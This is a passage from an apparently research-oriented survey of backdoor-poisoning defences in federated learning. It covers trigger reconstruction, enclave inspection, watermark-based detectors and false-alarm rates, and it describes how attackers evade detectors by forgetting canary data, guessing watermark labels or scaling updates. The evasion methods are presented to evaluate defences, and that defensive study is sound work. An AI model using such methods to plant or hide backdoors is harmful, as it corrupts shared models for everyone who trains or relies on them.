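Any defence that tests client models separately conflicts with secure aggregation. In one such protocol, described in *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024), the clients add noise that cancels out when the server sums their updates. Suppose one weight has changed by 0.2 in client A's model and by 0.4 in client B's, and the two clients have agreed on the secret random number 7.1. A adds it and sends 7.3, while B subtracts it and sends −6.7. The server gets the correct sum, 0.6, but cannot work out either client's change. The clients do this for every weight, so a single masked update is useless as a classifier, and a trigger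 search on it would find only effects of the noise.

FedGame's first two steps, averaging the updates and reconstructing a trigger, still work when the server sees only the combined model. The scoring step fails because the server has no individual models to test. The server may detect that the combined model has a backdoor targeting the class "bird", but it can't tell which client planted it.

The server could then repair the global model, as FLSAD does, or discard the round. BaFFLe, a defence that Rieger and colleagues compare with their own, discards the round when clients' tests of the combined model suggest an attack. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 10 per round, about two thirds of the rounds include at least one attacker, and discarding all of them would lose most of the training.

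Running the protocol on smaller groups would be a compromise. With 50 clients in ten groups of five, the server would see ten sums and could search each for a trigger. Finding one would narrow suspicion to five clients, and a lone attacker's backdoor would be diluted by a factor of five instead of 50. But each client's update would be hidden among only five, and two colluding attackers in different groups could cast suspicion on eight honest clients.

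FLIP avoids the conflict, since its server only averages, but it cannot identify the attackers either.

### What inspection reveals about clients

Hiding individual models helps protect clients' privacy. Rieger and colleagues list attacks that use a model's weights to infer whether a particular record was in the training data, what properties the dataset has or which labels it contains. Some attacks reconstruct whole training inputs. Averaging the models makes it harder to link such information to one client.

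In ordinary federated averaging, the server already holds every client model, so a trigger search gives it no new access. The search reduces privacy only if the system would otherwise have used secure aggregation, which the search rules out.

The results of a search can still reveal information about a client's data. For example, if a tiny mask is enough to make an honest hospital's model predict one diagnosis, most of that hospital's scans may show that diagnosis. FederatedReverse hides the updates but has clients report a trigger for each label in their data, so the reports reveal which labels each client has.

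SCRUB-FL could expose more, because a server that received one client's image generator could produce pictures resembling that client's data. Secure aggregation of the generators would reduce this risk.

### CrowdGuard: inspection inside enclaves

To keep the models private, CrowdGuard inspects them inside enclaves, protected areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Before sending a model, the sender can verify which program the enclave is running, a step called attestation.

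In each round, the clients send their models to an enclave on the server, which distributes them to enclaves on the clients. Each client's enclave runs all the models on that client's data and records the outputs of every layer. It measures how much each model's outputs differ from the global model's, using the client's own model as a reference. If statistical tests find a significant difference between models, the enclave splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as malicious and repeats the tests on the rest.

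The clients' verdicts then go back to the server. An attacker can feed false data to its own enclave, so the server also clusters the verdicts, keeps the larger cluster and adopts the most common verdict in it. This works only if fewer than half the clients are malicious.

Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard classified every model correctly as malicious or honest in almost all their experiments. These included one with 100 clients, 49 of them malicious, and one in which no two clients had images of the same label. The exception was the first round of training from random weights, when CrowdGuard accepted every model, but the attack still failed to implant the backdoor. Perfect scores across so many settings are unusual. Longer runs would be more convincing, because the comparison with other defences covers only one round, in which the global model's clean accuracy was 62%.

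Inspecting 20 models took 29.5 seconds per client in an enclave, compared with 12.8 seconds on a graphics card without one. Each enclave also needs all the models, which adds about 400 model transfers per round for 20 clients. The layer outputs are 94,218 numbers per image, or almost a gigabyte for a client's 2,560 images at four bytes per number. These demands may be acceptable for a few hospitals with powerful computers, the kind of setting Rieger and colleagues mainly have in mind, but they would be much harder to meet with thousands of phones.

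The privacy protection also depends on the hardware. Researchers have extracted data from enclaves through side channels, such as patterns in memory use. Rieger and colleagues exclude these attacks from their threat model.

A server could run a trigger search in the same kind of enclave that CrowdGuard uses, although CrowdGuard itself does not reconstruct triggers. In the timing experiment, running the models took 19.7 seconds in the enclave and 4.8 seconds on the graphics card, about four times as long. If a search slowed down by the same factor, DeTrigger's 0.71 seconds for 50 clients would become about three seconds, and Neural Cleanse's three minutes would become twelve minutes. Running the search in the clients' enclaves would also provide images from the right domain, which the server often lacks.

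### Updates that stay encrypted

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. The defence in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning* (Mastour, Haidar and colleagues, 2026) checks the inputs that people later give to the combined model, rather than inspecting those updates.

The defence looks for neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images but respond strongly to a trigger. It uses a small clean dataset to find the normal range of activation for each label, and rejects a prediction if the activations fall outside that range. In a model with 90% clean accuracy and a backdoor that worked 99% of the time, it detected all the poisoned images. Its practical value also depends on how many clean images it rejects.

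Mastour and colleagues point out that their method adds no overhead to training. However, everyone who uses the model has to run the check on every input. The backdoor also stays in the model, and the malicious clients can keep taking part. An inference check is therefore a reasonable last line of defence under encryption, but it does not replace a search that identifies malicious clients.

### BackdoorIndicator

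Some detectors need neither a trigger search nor images from the clients' domain. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) relies on the observation that a new backdoor helps to preserve an older one with the same target label. Before each round, the server takes 800 images unrelated to the task, gives them random labels from the task and trains the global model on them. Honest clients' training tends to erase these associations, but a client that plants a backdoor for "bird" tends to preserve them for the images that the server labelled "bird". The server then measures each returned model's accuracy on its images separately for each label, and flags the model if the accuracy for any label exceeds a threshold, which is 95% for CIFAR-10.

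BackdoorIndicator caught 99.2% of malicious updates from a single attacker who used a patch trigger late in training, and wrongly flagged 15.0% of honest updates. It also caught 86.4% of malicious updates when the trigger was a car in front of a striped wall, which a search for a small patch would be unlikely to find. In the main single-attacker tests on CIFAR-10, where the clients' data was strongly skewed, it flagged 15% to 41% of honest updates. With less skewed data, that share fell as low as 6.6%. Its worst detection rate in the main tests was 16.8%, against an early attack that had little success even without a defence.

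The server can easily obtain the images it needs. With random noise instead, it still caught 90.0% of malicious updates, but the share of honest updates it flagged rose to 41.3%. Reducing the number of images from 800 to 200 made little difference, but with 100 the server flagged more than half of the honest updates. When 60% of clients were malicious, it caught 93.8% of their updates.

An attacker who knows about the defence can train on clean data at a high learning rate to make the model forget the server's images, then plant the backdoor. This cut the detection rate to 53.0%. Limiting the size of each update raised the detection rate to 75.3% and kept the backdoor's success rate at about 10%.

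BackdoorIndicator gives the server a suspected target label but no trigger, so the server has nothing to stamp on images to repair a model or to try on other clients' models. The server could still use the label to shorten a trigger search. With one attacker among ten clients and the error rates above, BackdoorIndicator would flag about 2.3 models per round, and the server would need to search each for only one label, instead of running 100 searches.

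But such a search might repeat the detector's mistakes. If an honest client's model labels almost any unfamiliar image as a bird, it will score high on the server's "bird" images and also have a small mask for "bird".

### Coward

*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) attributes BackdoorIndicator's false alarms to the tendency of neural networks to assign unfamiliar images confidently to some label. Its own method uses the opposite effect to BackdoorIndicator's, in which a later backdoor with a different target label tends to erase an earlier one. The server takes 1,000 unrelated images, such as handwritten characters, and assigns each kind of character a fixed label from the task. It then subtly warps a fifth of the images and trains the global model to give all the warped ones the same label. An honest client's model should keep at least some of this association, called the watermark,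 while planting a backdoor should destroy it. The server flags a client if its model gives the watermark's label to fewer than 5% of the warped images.

The table shows the percentage of malicious updates caught, followed by the percentage of honest updates flagged. One client attacks with a patch trigger. A lower α means more skewed data.

| Dataset | α | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
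| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 97.5 / 23.0 | 99.0 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 93.0 / 31.0 | 99.0 / 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 95.0 / 47.0 | 98.0 / 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 76.0 / 43.6 | 98.0 / 8.6 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to BackdoorIndicator because it had to use handwritten characters, which Li and Dai had already found cause more false alarms than photographs do. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, switching to photographs lowered BackdoorIndicator's false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 24.0% to 14.2%, still about twice Coward's 6.7%.

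When 70% of clients were malicious and shared a trigger, Coward caught every malicious update and flagged 11.2% of honest ones. When the attackers used different triggers and targets, it caught 86.2% of malicious updates and flagged 14.6% of honest ones. The *Coward* paper describes detection in these multi-attacker tests as consistently above 99%, but the 86.2% result contradicts this.

An attacker whose target label matches the watermark's might preserve the watermark and escape detection. In a related test, an attacker tried to guess the watermark's label and plant a similar watermark alongside its backdoor. When it changed its guess every round, Coward caught only 62.5% of its updates. But the two patterns interfered with each other in the attacker's own model, and the backdoor's success rate in the global model reached only 22.9%.

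A missing watermark is weaker evidence of a backdoor than a working trigger, because training on unusual honest data can also erase the watermark. In one test, raising Coward's threshold from 5% to 20% increased the share of honest updates it flagged from 2.6% to 13.9%. A server with a reconstructed trigger could check whether the suspected backdoor works. Coward also does not identify the target label, although one flagged model assigned nearly all the server's images to the attacker's label, which suggests that the server could sometimes infer it.

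Both detectors also alter the model that every client receives. In the CIFAR-10 test with α = 0.9, clean accuracy was 90.5% with Coward and 91.2% with BackdoorIndicator, compared with 92.1% for FLAME, which plants nothing.

### FedMAST

FedMAST (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026, *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*) needs no images at the server. It summarises each update in 22 numbers, such as its size, its direction relative to the average and how much of the change lies in the last layers. It expresses each number as a distance from the median of the round's clients, in the same scaled units as Neural Cleanse's anomaly index. It then gives each client three scores, based on its largest deviations in the current round, its deviations from past rounds, and certain pairs of numbers that normally vary together. For a pair with deviations a and b, the score is √(a² + b²), so two moderate deviations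 of 2.5 give a score of 3.5. The server normally rejects a client that exceeds the threshold on at least two of the three scores. It also tracks slow changes in each client's updates over many rounds and can reject a client on those changes alone.

FedMAST accepted no malicious updates in four of the six main attacks. The hardest attack was LGA, which aligns each layer of a malicious update with the direction of honest updates. The server accepted 7.7% of malicious updates in that test and rejected 23.8% of honest ones. In five of the six attacks, it rejected between 9.8% and 23.8% of honest updates. The defence added about 2.7 seconds per round.

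The server tended to wrongly reject updates from the same honest clients repeatedly. In the six main experiments, it rejected 69.2% of the updates trained on five clients' datasets, and these rejections made up a third of all wrongful rejections. In a test of LGA with more skewed data, the five most affected clients had label distributions similar to other clients', so label skew alone does not explain why the server kept rejecting their updates.

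FedMAST uses a clean training history instead of clean images. Its main tests began with records from 50 attack-free rounds, which may be as hard for a server to guarantee as a clean dataset. In one test without that history, the server accepted malicious updates for two rounds and then rejected all 98 that followed. FedMAST also needs to recognise returning clients, so it cannot track an attacker who keeps registering under new names. Subramanian and colleagues leave that case to future work.

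FedMAST examines only the weights, so it does not show whether a rejected model has a backdoor or which label the backdoor targets. An honest client that the server keeps rejecting therefore has no way to prove that its model is clean. Running a trigger search on the rejected models could help, since the search tests what a model does and may not lead to the same mistakes. The server would have to search all ten labels for each rejected model, and it would need the clean images that FedMAST was designed to do without.

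## How reconstruction quality produces false positives and false negatives

A trigger search and FedMAST judge clients on different evidence, but both make mistakes. Many of the trigger search's mistakes come from the quality of the candidate trigger, and "quality" can mean three things.

### Likeness, power and separation

A candidate trigger may resemble the attacker's trigger, which TABOR measures with precision and recall and DeTrigger measures with trigger error. It may also move most images stamped with it to the target label. Finally, it may separate the clients, because backdoored models respond to it and models from honest clients do not.

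The table shows invented candidates for a task with ten labels. Each percentage is the share of stamped images that a model assigns to the target label.

| Candidate trigger | Backdoored models | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the attacker's trigger | 99% | 10% |
| Exact copy, after honest clients have inherited the backdoor | 99% | 95% |
| Patch that looks nothing like the attacker's trigger | 98% | 12% |
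| Natural shortcut to the target label | 99% | 97% |

Detection depends on how differently the malicious and benign clients' models respond to the reconstructed trigger. The unrecognisable patch identifies the malicious clients almost as well as the exact copy does. The natural shortcut changes predictions just as strongly but can't identify them, and neither can the exact copy once every client has inherited the backdoor.

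A reconstructed trigger can be powerful without looking like the original. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for triggers in models with planted backdoors. In one attack, the trigger was a second object in the picture, such as an airplane next to a car. The recovered pattern did not look much like the planted one but still had a very high success rate. They explain that the model had learned to respond to features of airplanes in general, so the search had no particular picture to recover.

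The server can infer little from a candidate trigger's power alone, because Neural Cleanse searches for a powerful candidate for every label, clean or not. To decide whether there is a backdoor, the server has to make a comparison, such as comparing the candidate's mask size with those for other labels, or comparing how different clients' models respond to it. FedGame's test with only 20 search steps fits this explanation, since malicious clients still received low scores even though the reconstructed trigger was rough.

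### Natural triggers in honest models

An honestly trained model can have small triggers of its own. Tao and colleagues looked for them in 56 published models that nobody was known to have attacked: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse computer code. They counted an image trigger only if it was no larger than the corresponding trigger in a published attack. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

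A patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, caused one ImageNet classifier to assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to a single label. Tao and colleagues compared this patch with a planted trigger that covered 4.6% of the image. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a text classifier's prediction for 90% of them.

On 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, natural patches had an average success rate of 88.3%, with a minimum of 75.9%. Each model's rate is the highest among the labels tried on it, so a typical label may be harder to reach. Neural Cleanse requires a 99% success rate and would have to enlarge many of these patches to reach it, which may partly explain why it found only 24 natural backdoors in the collection. If those models had come from honest clients, each of the 24 could have led to a false positive.

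Tao and colleagues found many more because they also looked for blended images, colour filters and triggers that change from image to image. This wider search can help a server catch more kinds of attack, but it can also lead the server to mistake more honest clients' models for backdoored ones.

Natural triggers appear to come mainly from the training data. In one experiment, most of the triggers constructed to work on three CIFAR-10 models at once also changed the predicted class of more than 70% of the images on five models with other architectures. Client models in a federated round have different training data but all start from the same global model, so a natural trigger found in one honest model will probably work on many of the others.

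Training can remove some of these shortcuts. When Tao and colleagues retrained a model on correctly labeled images containing reconstructed patches, the success rate of natural patches fell from 95.0% to 26.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. FLIP's honest clients train in a similar way to weaken backdoors. This training might also reduce false positives in a later search, though nobody seems to have tested this in federated learning.

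### Telling natural triggers from planted ones

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) filters natural triggers out of a scanner's results. One clean model from the TrojAI programme's competitions had to distinguish two blue octagonal signs that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. The scanner found a patch that made the model classify one sign as the other, and the patch resembled the second sign's symbol. It was as small as a planted trigger, but it reflected only the difference between the two signs.

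Ex-Ray assumes that a natural trigger uses the same features that ordinarily distinguish the two labels. It splits the network at an inner layer and looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values it can swap between images of the two labels so that the predictions swap as well. The result is a mask M₁ with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. It then does the same with images of the original label before and after stamping, which gives a second mask M₂. The trigger counts as natural if

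Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. For example, if M₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0.5) and M₂ = (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), the overlap is 2 and the smaller mask has a size of 2.5. The overlap is 80% of the smaller mask, so with β = 0.7 the trigger would count as natural. Ex-Ray also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask can do the other's job in swapping the predictions.

The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can also succeed by suppressing the features of the original label. Searching in only one direction can miss those features.

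The table shows the percentage of backdoored models that the ABS scanner found and the percentage of clean models that it flagged, with and without Ex-Ray.

| Models | ABS: backdoored models found | ABS: clean models flagged | With Ex-Ray: backdoored models found | With Ex-Ray: clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon triggers, round 2 | 92% | 39% | 72% | 3% |
| Filter triggers, round 2 | 94% | 53% | 74% | 6% |
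| Polygon triggers, round 4 | 96% | 70% | 73% | 11% |
| ImageNet patches | 100% | 41% | 100% | 0% |

Ex-Ray removed 199 of the 218 false positives in the polygon test of round 2, along with 56 of the 254 correct detections. If the error rates from this test applied to a federated round with one malicious client among ten, the server would flag about 3.6 honest clients with ABS alone and 0.3 with Ex-Ray. But the chance of missing the attacker at least once in five rounds, assuming independent errors, would rise from 34% to 81%.

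ABS flagged so many clean models partly because Liu and colleagues had it search for large triggers. The planted polygons covered 85 to 3,200 pixels, and when ABS was allowed to use up to 3,200, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. False positives also arose because Round 4 supplied only 2 to 5 clean images instead of 10 to 20, and it is easy to find a meaningless patch that works on so few.

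Ex-Ray itself needs clean images of every label, so a server that holds only road signs could not use it on a CIFAR-10 model.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue for a more basic limit, that planted triggers are indistinguishable from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted realistic hats onto pictures of cats in the ImageNet training set and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to label other animals as cats when they wore hats. A dataset could contain the same kind of pictures by chance. They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger for the label "tennis ball" in an ImageNet model trained on unmodified data.

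Every detector therefore relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Neural Cleanse assumes planted triggers are unusually small, and Ex-Ray assumes their features differ from those of the target label. An attacker who chose a bird's beak as the trigger for "bird" might pass Ex-Ray's test, because a beak helps any model recognize birds.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature improves when the training set contains one more such example. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, and that there is then no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. To illustrate the measure, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned dataset. Their defence uses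 an approximation that needs less computation, but a federated server can't use either method because it has no access to the training data.

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument is a bigger problem for excluding clients than for repairing models. If the goal is a robust global model, there is good reason to remove natural shortcuts along with planted ones. But excluding clients requires knowing whether someone planted the trigger, which may be impossible to tell from the trigger alone.

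Unlike someone inspecting a single model, a federated server can test a candidate trigger on both the client's model and the global model it sent out. If the trigger already works on the global model, it is not evidence against any particular client. This comparison also assumes that honest training does not create strong new shortcuts in one round. An honest client whose cat images all show cats wearing hats could violate that assumption.

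### How false alarms add up

A small difference in mask size can be enough for the server to flag an honest client. In the earlier example with ten masks, suppose the client is honest but has many pictures of birds, and its mask for "bird" has a size of 76 instead of the attacker's 28. The sizes are now 92, 88, 97, 101, 85, 94, 90, 99, 96 and 76. The median is still 93 and the scaled deviation still 6.67, so the anomaly index for "bird" is 17 / 6.67, or about 2.5. The server flags the client because the index is above 2, even though the mask is only 18% smaller than the median.

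The server also gives every client several chances to fail. If each clean label has a 2% chance of a false alarm and the labels are independent, the chance that an honest client gets at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

with ten labels, and 1 − 0.98⁴³ = 58% with the 43 labels of the road-sign dataset. In a round with ten honest clients and ten labels, the chance of flagging at least one of them is 87%.

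If one of the ten clients is malicious and the search always catches it, the server also flags an average of 1.6 honest clients, so only about 38% of the flagged clients are malicious. With 43 labels, the server flags 5.2 honest clients on average, and the malicious share falls to 16%.

The 2% figure assumes that mask sizes follow a normal distribution, but real rates vary a lot. Neural Cleanse's 23 false alarms on the YouTube Face model amount to 1.8% of its clean labels, but the Trojan Square model, with twice as many labels, had only one false alarm. Labels are also not fully independent, because "cat" and "dog" may be easy to reach for the same reason. If each label has a 2% false positive rate, a client with ten labels has a rate between 2% and 20%, however the labels depend on each other.

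A higher threshold reduces false alarms. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% per client requires a rate of at most 0.5% per label with ten labels, or 0.12% with 43. If mask sizes follow a normal distribution, the threshold must rise from 2 to about 2.6 for ten labels or 3.0 for 43. The honest client with the mask of size 76 would narrowly pass at 2.6. But strongly skewed data can produce much smaller masks than a normal distribution predicts, and any increase in the threshold also helps attackers evade detection.

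### How a backdoored model passes

If a search gets stuck and returns a mask of size 82 for the attacker's label instead of 28, the index is only 1.6, and the server accepts the model. The same server would exclude the honest client with the mask of size 76. A higher threshold would protect the honest client, but the server needs a better search to catch the attacker.

The search may also miss the attacker's trigger and find a natural pattern that makes the model predict the wrong label. This might happen in FedGame when the backdoor is weak in the averaged model. A longer search would then only refine the irrelevant pattern.

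Attackers can also use a kind of trigger that the search can't represent, such as the colour filters that Neural Cleanse mostly missed. Searching for more kinds of trigger helps, but it can also produce more false positives. In round 2, ABS's search for filters flagged more than half of the clean models.

Even the right kind of search can miss a weak backdoor, because moving nearly all the images to the target class then takes a larger mask. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that checks on the weights can also miss weak backdoors, because updates close to the honest average can pass any outlier test. They also argue that retraining on clean data easily removes these backdoors.

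In FedGame, a mediocre trigger can leave attackers with considerable influence even though it separates the clients clearly. Suppose six of the ten clients are malicious, and the server's trigger works on 60% of images in their models and 10% in the honest ones. The malicious clients each score 0.4 and the honest ones 0.9, so the malicious share of the weight is

(6 × 0.4) / (6 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.9) = 2.4 / 6.0 = 40%

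This is less than the 60% they would have under plain averaging, but still too much. If they multiply their updates by 1.67, as in the main experiments of Jia and colleagues, the global model moves 67% of the way to the attackers' model in one round.

The next table gives the malicious clients' combined weight for other triggers. In the last column, the trigger overlaps with a natural shortcut and also works on 40% of images in honest models.

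| Success in malicious models | Malicious weight if honest models respond to 10% | Malicious weight if honest models respond to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 64% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 14% | 20% |
| 97% | 5% | 7% |

When the reconstructed trigger works less often in malicious models than in honest ones, the attackers get more weight than plain averaging would give them.

The server could make better use of the same trigger by excluding every client whose model responds to more than 35% of stamped images. With response rates of 60% for malicious models and 10% for honest ones, this rule would flag all six attackers and no honest clients. With only ten test images, however, the rule would miss 5.5% of malicious clients and flag 1.3% of honest ones by chance. The server also can't know in advance that 35% is the right limit.

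Alternatively, it could raise each score to the fourth power before averaging, which would reduce the attackers' combined weight from 40% to 5.5%. But an honest client with a score of 0.6 would then get only a fifth as much weight as one with 0.9, instead of two thirds. Any rule that penalizes small differences in score more heavily also reduces the weight of honest clients with unusual data.

### One search or many

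If FedGame's one search per round had a 10% chance of returning a useless trigger, then in one round out of ten, all six attackers would score about the same as the honest clients. If the server instead searched each client model separately, with the same error rate and independent errors, it would miss all six attackers in one round out of a million.

Both designs miss an average of 0.6 attackers per round, but separate searches spread these misses across more rounds and miss at least one of the six attackers in 47% of rounds. The harm depends on the attack. With the scaling factor of 1.67, a single missed attacker alongside four honest clients moves the global model a third of the way to the attackers' model. If an attacker scales its update enough to replace the global model on its own, missing one attacker does as much harm as missing all six, so the shared search is safer because it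 fails in fewer rounds.

A shared search can also treat honest clients more evenly. If it finds a natural trigger that works equally well in every honest model, the honest clients' relative weights stay the same. Separate searches may flag some honest clients and not others because of small differences in mask size.

Even separate searches are not fully independent, because the client models can inherit the same shortcut from the global model. The 18% false-alarm rate would then be an average across rounds, with few false alarms in most rounds and many in others.

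DeTrigger's second test, which shares confirmed triggers between clients, combines some of the advantages. If four attackers share a trigger and the first test independently misses each one 10% of the time, all four escape in only one round out of 10,000. But a natural trigger can also be shared this way, and the transfer experiment by Tao and colleagues suggests that it might work on most of the honest models. Testing the trigger on the previous global model first would rule out many natural triggers, but an attacker who reinforced an existing backdoor would then go undetected.

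### What detection errors cost later

An error in one round can affect later rounds, since later models build on the result. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) studies what a server can do when it identifies malicious clients only after they have damaged the global model. The server could exclude them and train a new model from scratch, but the remaining clients would have to repeat all their work.

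FedRecover reduces this work by storing every global model and client update from the original training. It then starts again without the clients it has identified as malicious and estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

estimated update = old update + H(new model − old model)

H approximates how the client's update changes when the model changes. The server still requests real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five, and whenever an estimate is abnormally large. In one experiment with 40 malicious clients out of 100, a backdoor in a handwritten-digit model worked every time before recovery and 1% of the time afterwards. The clients did 88% less work than in full retraining.

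That experiment assumed perfect detection. Cao and colleagues also tested detectors that missed up to half of the malicious clients or wrongly excluded up to half of the honest ones. FedRecover's model had almost the same error rate as a model retrained from scratch, except with plain averaging when the detector missed at least 40% of malicious clients.

This comparison shows only that FedRecover usually adds little further damage, because the retrained model also included the missed attackers and excluded the same honest clients. The test also used an attack that pushed updates in a harmful direction to raise the error rate on all inputs, not a backdoor.

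A separate experiment tested the effect of missing backdoor attackers, using handwritten digits and the trimmed mean. The attackers who escaped detection increased their scaling to make up for those the server caught. For example, if the server missed eight of 20 attackers who had each multiplied their updates by 10, those eight multiplied theirs by 25 instead. Attack success stayed low, and the error rate on clean images rose slightly.

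The trimmed mean probably accounts for much of this success. In the original training, it discarded the 20 highest and 20 lowest of the 100 values for each weight. If it discards a similar share during recovery, it can remove extreme values from eight or ten missed attackers without any detector, whereas plain averaging would include them. These tests therefore do not show how many malicious clients a trigger search can safely miss.

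The results for false positives may not apply to trigger searches either. Excluding half of the honest clients does little harm if the remaining clients have similar data, which is likely if Cao and colleagues chose the excluded clients at random. A trigger search is more likely to flag clients with unusual data, and excluding those can harm the model, as in DeTrigger's experiment with rare digits.

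### Which error rates researchers publish

Comparing defences requires knowing how many honest clients each one flags and how many malicious clients it misses. Jia and colleagues do not report these counts for FedGame. They report attack success, clean accuracy and the average genuine scores of honest and malicious clients. These averages can hide a serious error. An average of 0.70 across four honest clients could mean that all four score about 0.70, or that three score 0.90 and one scores only 0.10.

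Lee and colleagues come closer with their plot of DeTrigger's first test, but they do not count the errors of either test.

Error rates are easier to find for detectors that do not reconstruct triggers. BackdoorIndicator, Coward and FedMAST report how many malicious updates the server caught and how many honest ones it rejected. Ex-Ray and FeatureRE also report counts of both kinds of error, but for finished models rather than federated clients. FLIP, FedBAP and SCRUB-FL do not decide whether individual clients are malicious, so they have no such rates.

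The attack success rate can't replace false positive and false negative rates. It may be the same whether a server excludes only the attacker or also excludes five honest clients. Clean accuracy might reveal the difference, but it may hardly change if the clients have similar data, and averaging can hide a loss confined to a few rare labels. Attack success may also stay low when the detector misses an attacker, because the backdoor was weak or other updates diluted it.
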